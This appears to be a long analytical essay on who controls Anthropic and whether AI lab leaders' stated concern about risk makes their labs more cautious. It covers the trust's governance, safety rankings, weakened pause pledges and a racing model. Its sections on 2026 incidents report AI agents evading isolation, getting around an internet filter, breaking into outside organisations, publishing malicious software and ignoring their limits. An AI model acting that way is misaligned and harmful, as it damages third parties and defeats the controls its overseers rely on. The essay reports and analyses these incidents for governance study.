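The founders' voting majority is much newer than the trust, which Anthropic announced in 2023. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the majority. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to use their joint share, since each has one vote. If no majority agrees, the share's votes generally divide the same way as the Class A holders' votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that a founder could give away 98% of his shares and keep his say.

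The 50.1% covers almost everything shareholders decide, including shareholder proposals, but not the election or removal of the trust's four directors. Issuing more shares can't dilute it. It can end only in particular circumstances, mainly if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic: Who controls the votes after he enters the stock exchange?*, the company would then take the share back without payment after a further 450 days.

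The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could keep choosing most of the board after the founders had gone. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, an arrangement companies once commonly used to slow hostile takeovers. The trust therefore looks likely to matter most in the long run, which may do little to reassure Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic who think AI could kill everyone within a decade.

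### Who can override the trust?

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty at the end of October. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment on 21 October.

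The trustees can't give orders to anyone at Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They can't dismiss Amodei either, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, though they can replace the directors who could. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions, which is misleading if it suggests a veto. Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but the trust can then act only through its directors.

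Who can change the trust itself is less clear. Anthropic called the trust an experiment when announcing it in 2023, and said that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could alter it without the trustees' consent, but did not say how large. In October 2026 loops read the company's certificate of incorporation, its basic legal charter, and found no such mechanism. The charter allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only if the trustees and large majorities of several classes of shareholder agreed. loops concluded that the means of dismantling the trust must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

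Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus later that month, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. That would explain why employees get special shares that vote only on limited matters. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get rid of a board they disliked, whereas Anthropic's employees may be able to help the founders do something similar by voting.

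### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The trustees think tests show a serious risk of losing control of it and want the company to hold it back. All seven founders think the safeguards are adequate and want to release the model in three weeks.

The trustees would start by asking the board to stop the release. Assume that the three directors whom the founders elected vote to go ahead:

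| How the trust's directors vote | Votes to stop | Votes to release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four vote to stop | 4 | 3 | The board stops the release |
| Three vote to stop, one to release | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |
| One seat is empty and the other three vote to stop | 3 | 3 | The chief executive decides, if the old rule still applies |

The trustees need all four of their directors to vote with them. If each were 80% likely to do so, independently of the others, all four would do so only about 41% of the time. In practice the directors would talk to one another and read the same test results, so they would be more likely to vote the same way, but they might all side with the founders. Directors also owe their duties to Anthropic, so one who honestly thought the model was safe should vote to release it, even if the trustees had appointed them.

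The trustees could then remove the director who disagreed and elect someone else. They would have less than three weeks to do it, and would need to find someone willing to join the company in the middle of a public fight and vote against its founders. The seat Kreps left in May was still empty in October. The trustees might move faster in an emergency, but they would do better to have a replacement in mind beforehand.

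If the new board ordered a halt, Amodei might well obey. Most chief executives follow direct instructions from their board. On the day of the listing, Amodei also promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If he refused, the board could dismiss him. The founders' 50.1% would not protect him, because it gives them no power over the trust's directors.

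At that point the founders would need the staff's support. They could ask employees to help overrule the trust, or resign and invite employees to join them elsewhere, as some of the founders did when they left OpenAI. If the staff followed them, the trustees would control the model but have hardly anyone left to study it or keep it secure.

But Anthropic's staff might not follow Amodei. Hundreds of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and many joined because the company promised caution. The seven founders might also split once the trustees published the test results. So the trustees would probably have a better chance of prevailing than OpenAI's directors had, provided they explained their decision on the first day. Their chances would be much worse if their reasons were vague, or if the dispute were really about Amodei's character.

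### Is the trust weak, or sensibly limited?

The forum discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF* includes a critic's argument that Anthropic's trust and board are weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The critic also complains that at least one director chosen by the trust has shown no concern about extinction. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the whole trust, which looks to him like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

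Anthropic's four trustees know about global health, national security, central banking and physics, but none of them is known for alignment research, as Christiano was. The Standard reports that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has run a company that has to test its products for years and sometimes abandon them, which is closer to what Anthropic may need than most business experience. But someone who can't judge an alignment test has to rely on the managers who ran it, and OpenAI's directors failed because they depended on managers in this way.

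The secrecy is harder to excuse. To judge whether the trust can stop a release, people need to know how many votes it takes to abolish the trust. For three years, Anthropic asked the public to regard the trust as a safeguard without publishing that number. loops thought the company might release the trust's agreements as part of the listing, but argued that it should not have waited.

The design's main strength is that the trustees are, as Anthropic describes them on the first page of its prospectus, financially disinterested. A trustee who votes to hold back a model loses nothing if the share price falls. Investors can't buy their way onto the trust or vote its directors out. The founders' share also prevents an activist fund or rival company from taking over Anthropic by buying its stock, and Amodei can't use that share alone.

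A company might also reasonably want some way to overrule the trust, because four part-time trustees could be wrong about a model, or a future group of them could care about something other than safety. Requiring employees' support would make it harder for the founders to overrule the trustees on a whim. Employees also know more about the models than shareholders do, although they own shares too.

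On balance, the structure protects Anthropic's leaders from investors much better than it protects the public from Anthropic's leaders. If the founders and trustees both want to delay a model, shareholders can do little except sell or sue. If only the trustees want a delay, they need four loyal directors, enough time, and staff willing to stay. Whether that is good enough depends mostly on one's confidence in the founders, which the trust was supposed to make less important.

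### Who can afford to walk away?

The legal right to control a lab gives little power if the staff, capital or computing power can leave. OpenAI's directors lost because their staff could move to another employer that had computers ready for them, while DeepMind's founders lost because they had no such alternative. In both cases the side that could manage without the other got its way, and the legal documents made little difference. Legal rights still had some effect at OpenAI, where the board obtained an inquiry and a different set of directors even though its position was hopeless.

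Anthropic has enough money to survive a short halt. The Tech Portal reports that it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, and that $69.8 billion of its commitments to suppliers fall due within 12 months. Delaying one model by six months would be expensive, but the company could afford it, particularly as it could keep selling its older models. But its commitments total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and it can't pay that without many years of growing sales. Directors who wanted to stop releasing better models altogether would have to renegotiate with suppliers, including Google, which has a competing lab and could use the chips itself.

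The staff have become richer and less patient with attempts to persuade them. Employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, but most holders must keep the rest for up to 180 days. A halt in that period would cut the value of shares they could not yet sell, much as Altman's dismissal threatened the sale that OpenAI's employees were expecting. Employees who have already sold may find it easier to support a halt or to resign. Those who resigned would have no right to take Claude with them, whereas Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology when it offered OpenAI's employees jobs.

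Trustees and directors could improve their chances before any dispute. They could agree with managers on which test results would stop a release, and publish the agreement so that staff would see a halt as the company keeping its word. They could also hire their own technical advisers, keep candidates ready for empty seats, and insist on enough cash to pay suppliers during a long delay. These steps would not stop a rival from hiring people who wanted to keep building. Only a rule that applied to every lab could do that, because engineers who quit over a halt would face the same restriction elsewhere.

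## Do labs whose leaders voice more concern act more cautiously?

A chief executive's own concern could make a lab safer without the board ever having to overrule them. If so, the labs whose leaders warn most should take more precautions than the rest. Dario Amodei has written the most about the dangers, and Elon Musk has warned about them since 2014. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 extinction statement. Mark Zuckerberg complains that other labs talk too much about doom.

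### How outsiders grade the labs

The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether outside experts test a model before release and how well a company protects whistleblowers. The institute collected public documents and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven experts on AI and its governance then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains to get each company's overall score out of 4.3.

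| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| **Overall score** | **2.66** | **2.28** | **2.01** | **1.32** | **0.65** |

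Apart from xAI, the labs rank roughly as their leaders' warnings would suggest. But Anthropic's lead over OpenAI disappears in existential safety, the domain closest to extinction risk, which covers plans and research for controlling systems that could match or outperform people. No company scored above a D+ in that domain.

Companies whose leaders voice more concern get higher grades partly because the index gives credit for statements. One indicator is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so Amodei's essays can raise Anthropic's grade directly. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing its 2025 statement against superintelligence. These indicators are all in the information-sharing domain. The companies stay in the same order without that domain, with the remaining letter grades averaging about 2.4 for Anthropic,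 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.3 for xAI.

A more serious weakness is that the institute had to rely mostly on what companies publish, and it says it could not verify their claims. So a lab that takes a precaution quietly gets less credit than one that announces it. The index leaves out spending on protecting model weights because labs rarely disclose it. Reviewers could also weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

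Some of the people involved have ties to the labs or to the campaign against extinction risk. Of the reviewers, David Krueger initiated the extinction statement, and Stuart Russell signed the pause letter and was a paid witness for Musk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, owns about 1% of Anthropic, which got the highest grade. Musk once gave the institute $10 million, but his company got a failing grade. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and nothing suggests that these ties improved any lab's grade, but a second assessment is still useful.

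*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on eight voluntary promises to the Biden administration. Most of the companies had made the promises in 2023. Wang and her colleagues turned the promises into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security could still score zero if it published little about it. The study didn't score Musk's lab, xAI, because it never made the promises.

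Anthropic therefore leads one ranking and OpenAI the other. The rankings are about a year apart and use different criteria, so their disagreement doesn't mean that either is wrong. But the ranking that puts Anthropic first isn't enough on its own to show that the most worried leader runs the most careful lab.

### What can a comparison of five labs show?

Suppose someone ranks the leaders by how strongly they have warned about AI, in the order Amodei, Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Zuckerberg. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well this agrees with the index's ranking of their labs. It uses the difference d between each lab's positions in the two rankings, where n is the number of labs:

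ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 12) / (5 × 24) = 0.4

Identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated ones would give about 0. Five labs can be ranked in 120 orders, and 31 of those would match the leaders' ranking at least this well, so a match this good would happen by chance about 26% of the time. If Musk is left out, the other four match perfectly, which would happen by chance only one time in 24, but removing the case that doesn't fit makes a pattern easy to find.

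Even a perfect correlation between leaders' concern and labs' caution would not show that the concern caused the caution, because the labs differ in many other ways. Google and Meta can fall back on advertising revenue if their AI businesses struggle. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, Anthropic has no such income, and more than 80% of its revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to release models quickly. However, it sells mainly to businesses, which want software they can trust, so some precautions help it win customers.

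A lab also has little reason to hold back a model that is no more dangerous than its rivals' models. xAI and Meta have usually been behind the leaders, so they have had fewer occasions to show restraint. Reporters, regulators and investors have watched OpenAI and Anthropic particularly closely in 2026. That attention could make a lab more careful whatever its leader believes, though it also exposes failures that might stay hidden at other labs.

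The labs influence one another too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He claims that once a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He gives no figures or examples, but if he is right, a comparison between labs would understate the effect of his concern, because part of that effect would be to raise OpenAI's and Google's grades. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

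Watching one lab over several years avoids some of these problems. Its leader stays the same and his views change slowly, so if his concern determines the lab's conduct, the lab should keep its promises even when they become inconvenient.

### Promises that the labs weakened

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team that was supposed to use it. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to giving it 20%.

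Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That August he said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This differs from the original pledge, because safety efforts could include stopping a chatbot from giving bad medical advice, which has little to do with aligning superintelligence. OpenAI has published no accounts that would let outsiders check either promise. The original pledge allowed four years, so OpenAI could technically still meet it by mid-2027, and its computing power has grown so much that doing so would take only a small share of it. But the researchers wanted the chips in 2023 and 2024, when other teams wanted them too.

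Anthropic changed its promise more openly. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would not help anyone if less careful developers carried on, and might make the world less safe because those developers would then set the pace.

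Anthropic could be right about that and still have given up something valuable. If two labs are level and each promises to pause only when it is ahead, neither will pause, however dangerous their models become. The 2023 pledge was more valuable because it didn't depend on what other labs did, and it helped attract employees and approval from people worried about AI. Amodei was still concerned when Anthropic dropped the pledge, having published his 38-page warning about powerful AI only a month earlier, but competition had become more intense.

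The other labs have moved in the same direction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. OpenAI, for example, said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would publicly acknowledge any such change, and make it only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Russell says that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than the policies themselves, which still require safeguards in most circumstances.

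### Models that attacked outsiders during tests

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned about losing control of AI, and their companies had the best-known failures to control it in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, investigated the attack and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

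Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency, one of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. Amodei has pointed out that Anthropic's incidents were less severe than OpenAI's, but OpenAI's are a poor standard for judging any lab.

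These failures are evidence that a worried chief executive is not enough to keep a lab's models under control. But they don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic are worse than their rivals. A lab that has strong models and tests them aggressively will have more chances to discover such behaviour, and a lab that publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't. The index can't be used to compare the labs on these attacks, because its evidence stops on 3 June, before the labs disclosed any of them.

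### What made the labs stop?

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The attack is the obvious explanation. OpenAI had also said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the highest level of cyber danger in its own safety rules. OpenAI still launched Astra on 3 September.

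OpenAI paused work again after an agent got around a filter on its internet access during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The company shut down that run, then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

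On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. No law required this, and it gave rivals a chance to gain ground. But an agent that ignores its limits is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, another attack on outsiders could have led to lawsuits, and US regulators were already investigating the industry. Altman's belief in the danger may have made him quicker to act, though a chief executive who had never thought about extinction might well have done the same.

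Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused the training environments it considered riskiest for several weeks. The most likely cause is again its models' break-ins. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and another break-in before the sale would have been embarrassing. Halting the tests reduced the chance of further harm to outsiders, but Anthropic also learned less about what its models could do.

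Meta delayed its Muse model, and Zuckerberg attributed the delay to concerns about safety and security. He mentioned it in September while arguing that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. The voluntary delay helped that argument, and outsiders have only his word for the reason. If he was telling the truth, a lab can delay a model over safety concerns even when its chief executive is impatient with talk of doom.

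Google DeepMind and xAI announced no comparable pauses, though Google restricted early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model. Without knowing whether the two labs had similar incidents, it's hard to say whether they were less careful or had less reason to pause.

The best evidence that a leader's concern makes a difference is Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as later writing that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Anthropic had discovered that the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, and it acted before customers could misuse it. Fear of liability could explain some of the delay. The government might also have intervened if Anthropic had released Mythos sooner, since the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend Fable 5, a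 successor with safeguards, within days of its release in June.

Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That is good evidence that it will sometimes give up business for its principles, although those principles have little to do with extinction. Its control over how customers use the model is limited. When reporters asked about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used it.

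Most of the pauses in August and September came within weeks after an incident, while the leaders had been warning for years. Altman, for example, was worried in 2015, and OpenAI paused its training for safety in August 2026. Concern may affect how a lab responds to an incident, and perhaps how hard it looks for one. The test of whether concern can make a lab slow down before anything goes wrong is what Anthropic did after Amodei called for such a slowdown.

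### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down how fast they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more powerful group of misaligned agents might do.

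He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling better ones. He thought experimenting on them during a pause would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he now believes that even an extra year or two spent improving alignment could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

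Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He also wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI development, with government support where the law makes this difficult. He wanted democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify it.

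Anthropic committed on its own to admitting the evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes an Anthropic co-founder as writing that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a lab was following the practices it claimed to follow. That would make an agreement to slow down much easier to enforce. But a lab can admit evaluators without slowing down, so Anthropic acted alone on the part of the plan that would delay it least.

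Altman promised the same access at OpenAI and said pacing had been a major topic there for weeks. Musk made no such promise. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Rai reports that Musk also suggested labs test one another's models before release. Later that month, xAI joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia in signing a voluntary agreement with the White House that included independent evaluation.

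### Letting the evaluators in

Anthropic kept its promise to admit evaluators within five weeks. In October it gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

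METR is the only organisation with this much access. Some other evaluators, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. When METR's researchers got their access, OpenAI had promised a similar arrangement but not yet started it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that those banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow practices established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, though he would still rather have six than none. Bank examiners also work for regulators that can issue orders, whereas METR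 can only publish its findings.

By December, Mowshowitz thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving evaluators as much access as an employee would have. He blamed the labs' wish to protect their intellectual property more than bad faith. Even so, Anthropic has let outsiders see much more than it had to, and it can't stop those outsiders from criticising it. This is a real change in safety practice, and Amodei's concern is a plausible cause.

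METR had already begun a separate study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. From mid-August to late October, it analysed internal data and interviewed staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought that help from AI explained much of the increase.

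The estimate is uncertain. METR's own researchers disagreed about some of it, and Anthropic removed a lot of detail from the published version. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that explaining the speed-up in full would have shown competitors how to go faster. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its work, but labs give it free use of their models. That might give METR a reason to go easy on Anthropic, but it published a finding that was awkward for the company two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. The result shows how much speed Amodei would have to give up to follow his own advice, but not that he ignored it, because most of the year METR measured came before his essay.

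### How much has Anthropic slowed down on its own?

According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic warned prospective investors in October that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Tech Trenches reported that Anthropic also disclosed a recent delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model, to protect the weights from theft. But Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that, apart from admitting evaluators, Anthropic would pace AI development only if the rest of the industry did too. He also read the filing as showing that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the process that Amodei most wants to slow.

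David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. The company's refusal to slow down unless its competitors do too doesn't show whether its concern is sincere.

On 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken some small steps on its own. It had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but had put this off until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, by his account, no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei described these measures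 as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, so the delay could be expensive. If a six-week delay pushed back all future growth by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because Anthropic kept releasing other models, including two on 9 November. Commercial interest could also explain part of the delay, because better protection for its weights guards Anthropic's most valuable property.

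Six weeks is also short compared with the year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. Suppose the delay stopped all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks, which it won't, and the company worked at twice the previous year's speed for the rest of the year. It would still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress as it had the year before.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. If a lab trained such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of this research for about 15% of its time as the newest model, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out for 66% to 99%.

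In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait almost too inadequate for words. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level of capability once self-improvement takes off. Six such waits would add up to 12 weeks. Anthropic could reply that its rivals would use a longer wait to overtake it, which is why Amodei wants a law. In that case, the 14 days show roughly how cautious Anthropic thinks it can be without one.

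Amodei's proposed law would also require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let regulators block dangerous training runs and releases. Anthropic would have to obey it too, so his support for it is better evidence of concern than another warning would be. But he gives no figures for the capability levels at which regulators should step in, and he still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill to outlaw superintelligence, wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

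Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. But index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise.

Tech Trenches doubts that anyone outside Anthropic could confirm the delay, since only the company knows when it planned to start and when it will. The delay's inclusion in the prospectus is some reassurance, because Anthropic could face legal trouble for inventing it. METR's six researchers should also be able to see whether pretraining begins in January, whether Anthropic has finished the security work by then, and whether anyone uses a new model for forbidden research during its first 14 days.

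## Why can a leader's goodwill fail even when it is sincere?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that people there understood well what was at stake, whereas many at OpenAI, where he had also worked, had not taken it in. He thought Anthropic was racing anyway because its people believed that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*. He had not seen the company compromise on safety, but he expected it to. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes his reason: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

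If Coxon is right, Anthropic's leaders could mean everything they say about extinction and still build something that causes it. Competition is the most obvious reason, but a leader's shares and friendships can also make it harder to act on those concerns.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up for speed. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winning team's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

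A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, µ, sets how much the race depends on capability. The higher µ is, the less a team gains by skimping on safety.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. Both start at 80% safety, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now one point more likely to cause a disaster. Cutting safety therefore pays, and the other team reasons in the same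 way. They stop at 50% safety, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. The general formula is:

s = µ / (en), or 1 if µ is at least en

The chance of disaster is then 50%, although both teams consider a disaster the worst possible outcome. Each team's expected value is only 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stuck to total safety. The problem also arises when hostility is less extreme. If e is 0.6, each team would much rather see its rival succeed than see a disaster, but the chance of disaster is still 17%.

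The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead. Rivals might also care less about winning if they agreed in advance to share the profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analyses this idea with the same model.

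Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

Knowing where each team stands is dangerous because teams can see when they need to take risks. Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is 0.3 ahead of the second, and e is 1. The leader can keep safety at only 30% if it wants to stay ahead. At that level the second team could win only by dropping every precaution, which would guarantee a disaster, so it doesn't try. With a lead of 1, the leader could choose total safety. Anthropic's revised policy, under which it would no longer pause without a significant lead, follows similar logic.

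The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one finishing line and one decision about safety, whereas labs release new AI systems every few months and can learn from failures. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a lab down. In *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that AI may have to be safe in some respects to work at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Businesses do pay for software they can trust, but they may not pay for protection against a danger that appears only in much more capable systems.

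Models with different assumptions give different results. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams complete a series of steps, and the risk from unsafe work falls on the team that does it, which fits an ordinary product failure better than extinction. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes recent work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of disaster. They can race forever only if the risk is low, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a slower pace. This is a good reason not to take the benefits of ignorance in the older model too literally, since labs that can't see what their rivals are doing can't easily agree to slow down.

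### Could one careful leader change the race?

Dario Amodei hopes for a "race to the top," in which a careful lab makes its rivals more careful too. Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example can be extended to include a leader who refuses to cut corners, a case they did not examine.

Suppose one team commits to total safety while its rival stays at 50%. The careful team wins just one time in eight, so the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. But the rival no longer needs to take such large risks to win. Its best choice is now about 82% safety, which still lets it win two-thirds of the time and cuts the chance of disaster to 12%. The careful team's expected value also rises, from 0.25 in the race to 0.33.

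The argument for leading by example is sound if the rival responds and trusts the commitment. But once the rival has relaxed to 82%, the careful team could raise its own expected value to 0.43 by cutting its safety to about 70%. A rival that foresees this won't relax. A leader's reputation for keeping promises is therefore valuable, and Anthropic damaged its own when it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause.

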